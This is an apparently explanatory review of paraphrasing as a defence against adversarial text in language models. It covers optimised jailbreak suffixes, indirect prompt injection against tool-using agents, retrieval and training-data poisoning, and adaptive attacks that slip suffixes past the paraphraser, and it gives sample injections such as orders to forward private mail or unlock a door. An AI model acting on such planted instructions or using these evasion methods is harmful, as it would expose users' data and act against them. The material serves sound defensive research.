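# Paraphrasing as a defence against adversarial text in language-model systems

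## What adversarial text is and how a paraphrase is meant to disarm it

Adversarial text is text that someone wrote, or had a computer optimise, to make a language model behave as an attacker wants. A paraphrase defence protects systems built on language models by having one model, the paraphraser, reword any text that comes from an untrusted source. The model that has to answer or act reads only the reworded version. It is called the target model because the attacker wants to change its answer or action. One model can do both jobs in separate calls. The defence rests on the guess that adversarial text works because of its exact words and stops working once the same content is expressed in different ones.

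### Tokens, and the routes an attacker can take

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word or part of a longer one. For example, "studying" may be split into "study" and "ing" (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*). The model turns each token into numbers and uses them to compute how likely every possible next token is. Two sentences that a person would call equivalent are therefore different inputs to the model, and can produce different outputs. Attack algorithms exploit this by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make the attacker's desired output more likely, often over thousands of rounds. The resulting text need not make sense to a reader.

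A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for burglary advice as dialogue for a novel. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompt injection, in which the user personally supplies the hostile input. Direct injection also includes cases where a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's refund rules.

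An agent is a model that can call tools, so it can act as well as answer. If a user asks it to move Thursday's meeting, it opens the calendar, changes the entry and e-mails the other guests. Agents make possible a different attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Shi and colleagues describe a user who regularly has an assistant summarise unread e-mail. The attacker sends that user a message containing an order to forward private mail, and the assistant reads it with the rest. The order can work because the user's request and the fetched message are in the same prompt, and current models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Such injections also occur outside laboratories, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 32,187 of the test cases in *BrowseSafe++* from ones that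 appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system answers a question using documents it first fetches from a collection. A help-desk model, for example, might look up the returns policy in the company handbook before it replies. Anyone who can add a page to the collection can supply text for the model to read. A pipeline links several language-model steps so that later steps read text that earlier ones produced or fetched. In a fact-checking pipeline, one step might extract the claims from an article, another search for evidence and a last one write the verdict.

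### The defence as an average

The procedure has four steps.

1. A text $x$ arrives from an untrusted source.
2. The system passes $x$ to the paraphraser $P$, together with a fixed instruction to reword it.
3. The paraphraser returns a new text $x'$.
4. The target model reads $x'$ and never sees $x$.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can paraphrase the same input $x$ in many ways. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, therefore treats a paraphrase as a random draw from a model given the instruction and $x$, so $P(x)$ is a probability distribution over rewordings.

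Now let $s(x)$ be the chance that $x$ succeeds when the target model reads it directly. With the defence in place, the success rate is the average of $s$ over the paraphrases:

$$d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x)}\,[\,s(x')\,]$$

The defence helps against a text $x$ when the text's success rate with the defence, $d(x)$, is lower than its rate without it, $s(x)$. Suppose a hostile text succeeds 80% of the time undefended. Nine times in ten, the paraphraser drops the part that matters, and the chance of success falls to 2%. One time in ten, it copies that part intact, and the chance stays at 80%. The defended rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 9.8%, and most of the remaining successes come from the intact copies. An attacker who can send the text twenty times, with an independent paraphrase each time, has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

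An attacker who does not know about the paraphraser looks for a text that makes $s(x)$ large, while an adaptive attacker looks for one that makes $d(x)$ large, and the two texts may be quite different. Since $d(x)$ is an average of values of $s$, it can never exceed the highest value that $s$ takes anywhere, so paraphrasing cannot give the attacker better odds than the best possible undefended text. But attackers rarely have the best possible text. For the text they do have, $d(x)$ can exceed $s(x)$, and researchers have measured such cases.

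Shi and colleagues set up the attacker's problem in much the same way, but without a paraphraser. Their attacker does not know the user's exact request or the private data that will be in the prompt, and so looks for a text with a high expected success rate across the possible requests and data. A paraphraser adds one more unknown for the attacker to average over.

### Wording and meaning

Whether $d(x)$ falls depends mostly on what carries the attack. Imagine a shopping assistant that reads customer reviews and advises people on kettles, and a rival manufacturer who wants it to warn buyers off one kettle. The rival could post this review: "Boils quickly and the lid fits well. vellum prong ;; tark oblique 9 senna." Assume an optimiser has found that the string at the end makes the target model call the kettle unsafe. (The string here is made up and does nothing.) Or the rival could invent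 a recall and post: "Boils quickly, but the maker recalled it in March because the handle melts."

A careful paraphraser would turn the review with the tail into something like "It heats water fast and has a well-fitting lid," dropping the tail because it has no meaning to preserve. The recall story would become "It heats water fast, though the manufacturer withdrew it in March over melting handles," which keeps the lie while changing nearly every word of it. To remove the lie, the paraphraser would have to check facts, which is a different job and requires evidence it doesn't have.

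The nonsense tail is a wording-dependent attack, meaning that it works only with particular words or tokens and fails when the same meaning is put differently. Its $s$ is high at one point and low all around it. The false recall is a meaning-dependent attack, which works because of what the text says. Every faithful paraphrase therefore has about the same $s$, and $d(x)$ is close to $s(x)$.

Many attacks may or may not survive paraphrasing. For example, a product review might contain a planted order, in plain English, to recommend another brand. Because the order has a meaning, the paraphraser might pass it on as an order or soften it into a statement that the reviewer recommends another brand. The paraphraser is itself a language model, so it might also obey the order.

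*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) measures an attack that relies mostly on meaning rather than exact wording, in which a purchasing agent reads a sentence and acts on it. The researchers tried sixteen framings of the sentence across fifteen product categories. Models from the Flash-Lite line acted on it in 73.3% of trials, and Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, did so in 30%. If only one of the sixteen framings had worked, and the trials were evenly spread, the average could not have been much above 6%. The framings came from the researchers and not from a defensive paraphraser, so neither figure is a success rate against a paraphrasing defence. The figures show that $s$ can stay high over a wide range of wordings, and that how high depends on the target model.

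### Where the paraphraser sits

"We paraphrase the input" can describe at least four defences, which touch different text and stop different attacks.

Paraphrasing the user's prompt is a defence against jailbreaks, but it can lose details of what the user wanted. A request such as "answer in exactly five words, all lower case" is easy to damage. Paraphrasing a retrieved document, web page or e-mail is meant to counter indirect injection. It leaves the user's request unchanged but can lose evidence, such as a figure, a quotation, or a part number that looks like a meaningless string.

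An agent chooses among tools by reading short descriptions of what they do, written by the tools' suppliers. An attacker can write a description that gets a tool chosen for reasons unrelated to its quality. A paraphraser that rewrites the descriptions before the agent reads them is meant to tone down the persuasive language while preserving exactly what they say about each tool's function, inputs and limits, because the agent relies on those details when it calls the tool.

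Unlike the other text that can be paraphrased, the search query normally comes from the user and contains nothing hostile. Rewording it changes which documents the system fetches, but not the wording of any poisoned document that it still fetches. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing the query, with five paraphrases per query, against documents containing a fragment that the attacker had optimised to get them retrieved. Attack success typically dropped by less than 10%. When the researchers optimised the fragment against several paraphrases of the query at once, attack success returned to its original level or exceeded it. This is a poor result for query paraphrasing, but it doesn't show how well rewording the documents would have worked.

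*Be Kind, Rewrite* applies the rewriter to training data, to remove poisoned examples before a model learns from them. Plain paraphrasing did only moderately well, with average attack success rates between 29.1% and 50.3% depending on the model. The paper's own method also gives the rewriter similar benign examples to guide the rewrite.

### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target model does what the attacker wanted, but papers differ in what they count as an attempt. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) count the inputs for which an attack algorithm finds a working modification. Shi and colleagues generate hostile texts, pick the most successful one, and report how often it works across conversations not used to create it. These two rates cannot be compared directly.

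Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes correctly with the defence on. It has to be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a paraphraser that returned no text would stop every attack but also remove the text that legitimate tasks need. Studies of classifiers usually report utility as accuracy on clean inputs.

A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised to get past it. The difference in results is often large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks against each of a set of defences for agents. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

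Chen and colleagues found a much wider gap by letting an attacker learn from the agent, mostly with no separate defence in place. They started with injections from real websites and ran each against an agent. When one failed, a second model worked out why and rewrote it, for up to 64 tries. Across seven target models, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, rising to between 30.66% and 95.41% after revision. Some of that rise comes from having 64 tries instead of one. Even so, a low success rate for a fixed text, with or without a paraphraser, is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can watch the agent and revise the text.

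How well an attacker can adapt depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and how the defence works. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and see the output. "Gray-box" access falls between the two, but definitions differ. Shi and colleagues use the term when the attacker can see extra information such as output probabilities, while Jain and colleagues use it when key parts, such as the parameters, stay secret. A paraphrase defence involves two models, and an attacker may have different access to each. If a company keeps its target model secret but uses a freely downloadable paraphraser with a published instruction, attackers have white-box access to the paraphraser.

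### From purified images to laundered text

The idea is older than chat models. Image classifiers can badly misclassify a picture when someone adds a carefully computed pattern of faint noise to it, and from 2017 researchers tried to clean pictures before classification, a step they called purification. *PixelDefend* (2017) goes through an image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the one to which a generative model of clean pictures assigns the highest probability, within a set distance of the original. Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, replaces the whole image with a close match from a generator trained only on clean data. Both failed against adaptive attackers, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) records that the same attack technique worked on each. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used a stronger kind of generator, a diffusion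 model, which adds random noise to the picture and then removes it step by step. *MANI-Pure* (2025) describes diffusion models as the backbone of the field since then.

Words can't be altered by imperceptibly small amounts, so attacks on text classifiers swap them for near-synonyms or introduce typos. Gupta and colleagues describe the usual search, in which the attacker makes one small change, keeps it if it lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label, and repeats until the label flips. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item about a police force warning of e-mail fraud, which a classifier correctly filed under science. An attack program then changed "fraud squad" to "hoax battalion" and made one other swap. A person can still tell roughly what the item is about, but the classifier filed it under world news.

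Researchers have built several defences that rewrite the text. An early one hides some of the tokens and has a language model fill the gaps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats it as the forerunner of later text purifiers. Gupta and colleagues trained a rewriter called ATINTER on pairs of attacked and original sentences, including every intermediate stage of each attack, plus untouched sentences that it had to return unchanged. They distinguish this from paraphrasing because ATINTER learns to undo the damage as well as keep the meaning. On a standard set of film-review sentences, it improved accuracy under attack by more than 4% over the best earlier defence and reduced accuracy on clean text by 0.5%.

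General-purpose chat models then seemed to make the special training unnecessary. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each input before it went to a classifier. They also tested backdoors, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger, such as a rare meaningless word, later makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen label. When the trigger was a word, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate on a news classifier from 100% to 2.67%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.52% to 91.22%. Paraphrasing worked much less well when the trigger was a biblical writing style, and in the worst case 63.55% of attacks still succeeded. Style is spread over the whole sentence, and many of the sentences in that test were fragments that left ChatGPT little to rephrase.

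Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, extended the method. They had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarise and back-translate each text (into another language and back), then combined the classifier's predictions on the three versions by vote. In one test, a synonym-swapping attack cut accuracy to 4.69%, and reformulation brought it back up to 79.06%. Accuracy on clean text rose slightly, from 91.70% to 92.06%. The researchers created the attacked texts before reformulating them, so these results are for a static attack.

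The choice of paraphraser and instruction matters more than such figures suggest. Moraffah and colleagues and *Text Laundering* both tested TextFooler, a synonym-swapping program, against the same type of classifier on the same news collection, and it reduced accuracy to 19.4% and 19.86% respectively. Plain paraphrasing by an OpenAI chat model then raised accuracy to 52.7% in Moraffah and colleagues' study and 83.25% in *Text Laundering*. Moraffah and colleagues reached 81.3% with a longer prompt, but that prompt told the paraphraser the correct label, which no defender has in practice.

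Testing on classifiers also makes the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who swaps synonyms must preserve the text's meaning, or the classifier's new label would not be a mistake. Every such attack therefore depends on wording, and a faithful paraphrase is close to the ideal defence against it. Jain and colleagues, who brought the idea to chat models in 2023 as an analogue of image purification, point out that attackers there don't have to preserve meaning. No person inspects the input, and the text can say anything, at any length the model accepts.

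## Optimised suffixes against chat models in 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that finds a suffix to append to a forbidden request so that a chat model answers it. The suffix usually looks like noise. That September, Jain and colleagues tested several simple defences against GCG, and their paper made paraphrasing a standard baseline. The target models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but researchers still copy the paper's set-up when they need a paraphrase defence to attack or to compare with their own method.

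### How the search finds a suffix

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is", since a model that starts this way often goes on to comply. For a request $q$, a suffix $z$ and a chosen opening $r$, it tries to make this loss small:

$$L(z) = -\log p(r \mid q, z)$$

GCG uses the model's gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, to estimate which token replacements at each position would lower the loss. The estimates are rough, so the algorithm runs the model on several hundred promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, but suffixes found on open models often worked on closed ones.

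Jain and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps to find 20-token suffixes that worked on two small open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The search took 513,000 model evaluations, or 513 per model at each step. They estimated that this was five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier takes.

The search scores each suffix as an exact string, without checking whether slightly different versions also work, so the attack it finds tends to depend on precise wording. A paraphraser will usually drop such a suffix as meaningless and restate only the request.

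GCG suffixes may have some meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and read the results. The model dropped the suffix in only 17 and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83. Of these instructions, 25 were for a particular output format, 23 for code, 17 for a change of tone, 10 for role play and 8 for another language.

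Ji and colleagues tested whether a paraphraser recovers a suffix's effect on the model or just invents a meaning for noise. They showed people one response from the model and two paraphrased prompts, made from different suffixes for the same request. People picked the prompt behind the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the paraphrase recovers part of the suffix's effect. But the paraphrased prompts are much weaker attacks. In the same paper, putting a separate paraphraser in front of Vicuna-13B cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 100% to 20%.

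### What paraphrasing did to the attack

Jain and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, as the paraphraser, with a one-line instruction to paraphrase the sentences that followed. They set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.7 and limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. The targets were Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca-7B, a third open model that they had not used to optimise the suffixes. The table gives the attack success rates.

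| Target model | Plain request, no attack | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

A perfect paraphraser would remove the suffix and leave the request, so the attack success rate under the defence should be compared with the rate for plain requests. By this comparison, paraphrasing removed the suffix's whole effect on Vicuna and 63 of the 65 percentage points that the suffix had added on Guanaco.

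Alpaca is a poor test of whether paraphrasing disrupts the suffix, because it already answered 95% of the requests with no attack and the suffix added only one point. Its rate fell to 88% with the defence because gpt-3.5-turbo sometimes recognised a harmful request and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. Jain and colleagues count this as a possible second benefit, since an attacker must also get past the paraphraser's safety training. Some of the improvement in the other two rows may therefore come from these refusals rather than from rewording. Because Alpaca complied with nearly everything, its seven-point drop from the no-attack rate gives a rough estimate of the refusals' effect.

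Jain and colleagues also tracked individual attempts on Vicuna. They write that paraphrasing reduced successes from 74 to 5, but the success rates of 79% and 5% would fit slightly better with 79 successes in 100 attempts, of which paraphrasing stopped 74. No failed attack succeeded after paraphrasing. This is reassuring, but it rests on one model and few failures, and later studies found exceptions.

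The scoring counted a reply as a success if it contained none of 29 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", so nonsense could pass for compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks written in languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% under this kind of keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged the replies against stricter instructions. The 2023 percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often the models gave real help. Comparisons between columns are more reliable, because the same rule applied to all of them.

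### The price in answer quality

To measure how paraphrasing affects utility, Jain and colleagues paraphrased ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Win rates against the older model fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco.

Part of the loss may have occurred because gpt-3.5-turbo occasionally answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts containing worked examples for the model to imitate.

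"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" concluded that the most realistic use of paraphrasing was on prompts already flagged by a detector. The paper's detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It caught practically every GCG prompt but also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Refusing that many ordinary prompts would be untenable, but paraphrasing them is much less disruptive, and the rest go through unchanged.

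### Splitting the tokens instead

The same paper tried retokenisation, a milder way to disturb the suffix that leaves every character in place but splits the text into smaller tokens than usual. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging short pieces into longer ones, and the defence skips a random share of those merges. If a suffix depends on a particular sequence of tokens, the new splits should stop it from working, while ordinary text should remain readable to the model.

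When the defence skipped 40% of merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The defence also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to refuse requests in their normal tokenisation, and that this carried over poorly to unusual tokenisations.

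Paraphrasing avoids this problem because it produces ordinary prose, tokenised in the usual way, which is the kind of text on which the models had learned to refuse. On Vicuna, it reduced the attack's success rate to that of plain requests without the suffix, and it did not raise the rate for plain requests.

### Getting the suffix past the paraphraser

All the results so far come from static attacks. Jain and colleagues also described how an adaptive attacker could proceed in two stages. The attacker first finds a suffix that breaks the target model, then optimises a second text that makes the paraphraser output the request and the first suffix exactly, so that the target receives the working attack. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker looks for an $x$ for which $P(x)$ puts most of its probability on a single output with a high $s$, which makes the average $d(x)$ high too.

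Jain and colleagues showed that the second stage is possible when the attacker has the paraphraser's parameters. They used GCG to find an input that made a small open model return all ten tokens of a chosen suffix. (The main text names the model as LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the appendix as Vicuna-7B.) This was a single demonstration, and later researchers measured success rates on agents. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be much harder when the paraphraser's parameters and instruction are secret, which they considered the realistic case.

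Within months it turned out that attackers did not need the second optimisation. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) replaced harmful content with an unambiguous rule that a reply is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word, even when a question invited it, and used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts before they reached the models. Against ordinary GCG suffixes, this combined defence held in 100%, 100% and 99.6% of cases.

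Then they added a request in plain English for the paraphraser to copy the suffix unchanged. The attack exploited the fact that ChatGPT often followed this request instead of rewording the text. The defence now held in 10.2% of cases for a model based on Llama, 37.5% for Vicuna and 17.9% for Llama-2-chat. The attacker needed the target models' parameters to find the suffixes, but not ChatGPT's, so keeping the paraphraser's parameters secret did not provide the protection that Jain and colleagues had hoped for.

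In one respect, the test is easier for the attacker than a real jailbreak, because questions about the colour purple are harmless and ChatGPT had no reason to refuse to paraphrase them. With a harmful request, the paraphraser's safety training would have blocked some attempts, as it seems to have done when paraphrasing prompts for Alpaca.

### Several rewrites, or a guess from the answer

Because a single paraphrase may let an attack through, semantic smoothing, the method of Ji and colleagues, rewrites the prompt several times and takes a vote. The target model answers each version, a judge model labels each answer as compliance or refusal, and the system returns an answer with the majority label. The rewrites include paraphrases, summaries, translations, spelling corrections and changes of tense, and a small trained network chooses among these types for each prompt.

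Taking a majority vote across several paraphrases strengthens a defence that mostly works and weakens one that mostly fails. If each of seven independent paraphrases has a 20% chance of letting the attack through, the attack wins the vote only about 3% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the attack wins about 97% of the time.

Ji and colleagues tested the method against GCG and two attacks that produce readable text. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The first test used prompts that had all succeeded on undefended Vicuna-13B. After a single paraphrase, 20% of the GCG prompts still worked, as did 36% of the PAIR prompts and 50% of the AutoDAN prompts. Voting over several paraphrases reduced GCG's success rate to 12%, but PAIR's was still 40% and AutoDAN's 52%. Voting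 over summaries reduced the rates to 4% for GCG and 28% for each of the readable attacks. A summary can drop the fictional story that an attacker wraps around a request, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

The full method, with its trained choice of rewrites, reached 2%, 20% and 26%. It also reduced utility less than the single paraphrase did. On a test of whether answers meet exact requirements, such as using only lower case, Vicuna scored 46.8% undefended, 29.8% with the single paraphrase and 44.2% with the full method. The network had learned to summarise suspicious prompts and make only light edits to ordinary ones.

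When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended system, so that the attacking model received the defended replies, the single paraphrase gave little protection. PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests against undefended Vicuna, 70% with the paraphraser and 34% with semantic smoothing.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, got a similar result for paraphrasing. On Vicuna-13B, 92% of PAIR's attacks succeeded with no defence, 20% when the model was paraphrase-defended but PAIR ran without knowledge of the defence, and 96% when PAIR ran against the defended system. The corresponding rates were 36%, 10% and 46% on Llama-2-13B, and 64%, 22% and 36% on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test used only 50 requests, so the increases over no defence on Vicuna and Llama-2 amount to two and five requests. The scoring was also lenient towards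 the defences, because a judge rated each reply for harm from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

Their own proposal, backtranslation, infers a request from the model's answer instead of rewording the attacker's prompt. It involves no second language, despite its name. The target model first answers the original prompt. A second model reads only that answer and guesses what request could have produced it, and the target model then responds to the guess. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the system returns the first answer unchanged. For example, a long story about a criminal mastermind planning a heist becomes a bare request to steal from a valuable target, which the model refuses.

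The attacker can influence the guess only through the target's answer, which is harder to control than a prompt. Against Vicuna with back-translation, PAIR succeeded on 6% of requests when the attacker did not know about the defence and on 44% when the attacker did. Back-translation works only if the target model would refuse the request when it is stated plainly, so it could not have helped Alpaca. It also more than doubled Vicuna's average time on ordinary prompts, from 41.6 seconds to 86.9, while paraphrasing raised it to 45.4. Stopping the second response as soon as it was clear whether the model was refusing cut the time with back-translation to 49.9 seconds.

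### How paraphrasing fares in recent tests

Suffixes of the 2023 type are much less effective against stronger models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave each attack of this type up to 15 tries per request with no defence added. GCG suffixes succeeded on every request against Vicuna, but on only 15% against GPT-4o and 2% against Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests, given the same number of tries, succeeded on 7% and 5%. Paraphrasing can therefore do little to lower the success rate of these suffixes against models like these. The newest proprietary models resisted so well in pilot runs that Luo and Han left them out of the comparison. Attacks that disguise a request inside another task were much more effective, and the best of them succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.

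Optimisers have since improved, a possibility Jain and colleagues had left open. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested the paraphrase defence with gpt-4o-mini as the paraphraser and Llama-3-8B as the target. Four older methods, all with 20-token suffixes, succeeded on 4% to 12% of requests, while the new method succeeded on 98%. The new method adjusts its goal and the length of the suffix during the search, and the replies that guide it have passed through the paraphraser. A search can run for up to 30 rounds and counts as successful if any one of its test replies does what the attacker wanted.

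The resulting suffixes averaged about three tokens and read like ordinary phrases. The attack used to depend on wording, but with these suffixes it depends largely on meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps.

Many jailbreaks do not depend on exact wording. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public forums, code repositories and papers, and ran them against six current open models. They tested semantic smoothing with seven rewrites per prompt. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 13.33% without the defence and 16.00% with it, although nobody had tuned the prompts to evade it.

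Without the defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so nearly all the successes came from the other two. With it, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite 4.1. Pratap and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing occasionally puts a request into a form the model has not learned to refuse. That may be right, but rises of this size, on 100 conversations without the defence and 200 with it, could also be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that semantic smoothing didn't help, and that the choice of model mattered far more than the defence.

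Luo and Han's comparison suggests that checking prompts works better than altering them. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, single defences that modify the prompt, for instance by adding a safety reminder, reduced attack success by 2% to 18% on average. Single guard models, which read the prompt and block it if it looks harmful, reduced it by 54% to 80%. Luo and Han chose their attacks for success against undefended models, so the guards, too, have not yet been tested against attacks designed to evade them.

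## Tool-using agents and an attacker who knows about the paraphraser

Unlike a jailbreak, an injection against an agent usually asks for something the model does routinely, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment. Such a request is wrong only because of who it comes from, so the attacker may not need an optimised string. If an e-mail asks a home assistant to unlock its user's front door, any faithful paraphrase will ask for the same thing. To give the agent less reason to act on the request, the paraphraser would have to drop it or turn it into a report that somebody had made it.

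In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents and built an adaptive attack against each. Three try to detect injections. Three others change the agent's prompt by warning it about outside instructions, putting delimiters around outside text or repeating the user's request at the end. The remaining two are paraphrasing and fine-tuning the agent on injections it had resisted. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. In a later study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences against both jailbreaks and injections.

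### A hundred poisoned tool responses

The test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 situations in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. Zhan and colleagues drew 100 at random. In 50 of them, the instruction would harm the user directly, for example by starting a financial transaction. The other 50 were data thefts, which required the agent to look up private information, such as health or payment details, and send it to the attacker. The 100 cases reuse 52 attacker instructions and 16 user scenarios, so they are less varied than 100 independent cases would be.

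One agent was Vicuna-7B, prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to call tools. The researchers assumed that the agent had already fetched the poisoned text, and they judged only its next one or two outputs. A direct-harm attack succeeded if the agent called the harmful tool. A data theft succeeded only if the agent made both calls, with GPT-4 inventing the private data that the first would have returned. Garbled outputs counted as failed attacks. Checking for tool calls is less ambiguous than searching replies for typical refusal phrases, as the 2023 jailbreak tests did.

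In the paraphrase defence, the agent's own model reworded the outside content, following a one-line prompt. The adaptive attack used the two-stage method that Jain and colleagues had sketched in 2023. One optimised string makes the agent call the attacker's tool, and another makes the paraphraser reproduce that string and the attacker's instruction. On Vicuna the strings were 20 and 40 tokens long. Llama was harder to attack, and the researchers used a 5-token string for the agent and a 150-token string for the paraphraser, running 2,000 rounds of search to find the longer one.

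### What the paraphraser removed

| Text the attacker planted | Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | None | 56% | 9% |
| Instruction with a string optimised without regard to the paraphraser | Paraphrasing | 53% | 8% |
| Instruction with strings optimised against the paraphraser | Paraphrasing | 79% | 54% |

After paraphrasing, instructions with static strings succeeded about as often as plain instructions did with no defence. The differences, three points and one point, are well within chance for 100 cases. The simplest explanation is that paraphrasing cancelled the effect of the string but not that of the instruction.

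Another result for Llama supports this. Zhan and colleagues also tested the static strings against a perplexity filter, which blocks odd-looking text but leaves the rest unchanged, and 22% of the attacks succeeded. The strings must have succeeded at least that often without the filter, so paraphrasing cut their success rate from at least 22% to 8%. It removed the advantage of the optimised wording, which is why Jain and colleagues had proposed it.

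Paraphrasing was much less effective against the injected instruction itself. On Vicuna, it was one of the four defences that left the success rate of plain injections highest, whereas fine-tuning cut that rate from 56% to 12%.

Adapting the strings raised the success rate against the same defence by 26 points on Vicuna and 46 on Llama. Some of the gain may come from the additional string and the longer search, but knowing about the paraphraser clearly mattered. When Zhan and colleagues tried each adaptive attack against the other defences, the attack built for paraphrasing did far better against paraphrasing than the other attacks did, so an attacker who prepares for the wrong defence loses much of the benefit.

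### Why 79% is not a rise from 56%

Zhan and colleagues point out that their adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the original attacks had before anyone added a defence. The original attacks used a plain instruction and succeeded 56% of the time. The adaptive attacks attached two optimised strings to the instruction and succeeded 79% of the time against agents defended by paraphrasing. Because both the text and the defence changed, the difference doesn't show that paraphrasing made the agents easier to attack.

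As before, $s(x)$ is the chance that text $x$ succeeds against the undefended system, and $d(x)$ is its chance after paraphrasing. The misreading compares $s$ for one text with $d$ for another. Comparing $s$ and $d$ for the same text shows how paraphrasing affects that text, but measuring how well it protects against a capable attacker requires comparing the best attack on each system. The best attack on the paraphrased system can't succeed more often than the best attack on the undefended one, so the practical question is how much less often it succeeds. The table doesn't show this, because none of its three rows gives the success rate of an optimised string with no defence.

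Zhan and colleagues also tested optimised strings against an undefended Llama agent on AgentDojo, another benchmark of agents under injection. In this small test of 16 cases, adding an optimised string raised the number of successes from 1 to 9 (6.25% to 56.25%). On InjecAgent, the success rate rose from 9% for a plain instruction with no defence to 54% for adaptive strings sent through the paraphraser. The benchmarks differ too much for a close comparison, and the researchers did not test paraphrasing on AgentDojo. Still, the AgentDojo result shows that optimised strings can produce a rise of this size without a paraphraser.

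A fairer comparison uses optimised text on both sides. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an optimised injection that lost 32% of its performance against a set of defences that included paraphrasing. The researchers then optimised a text for its average success across random transformations, much as an attacker would maximise $d(x)$. This new attack did better against the defences than the original did without them. That doesn't show that the defences helped the attack, because the original came from a search over five training examples and was probably not the best available. The second search may have found a stronger text.

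### Two older benchmarks

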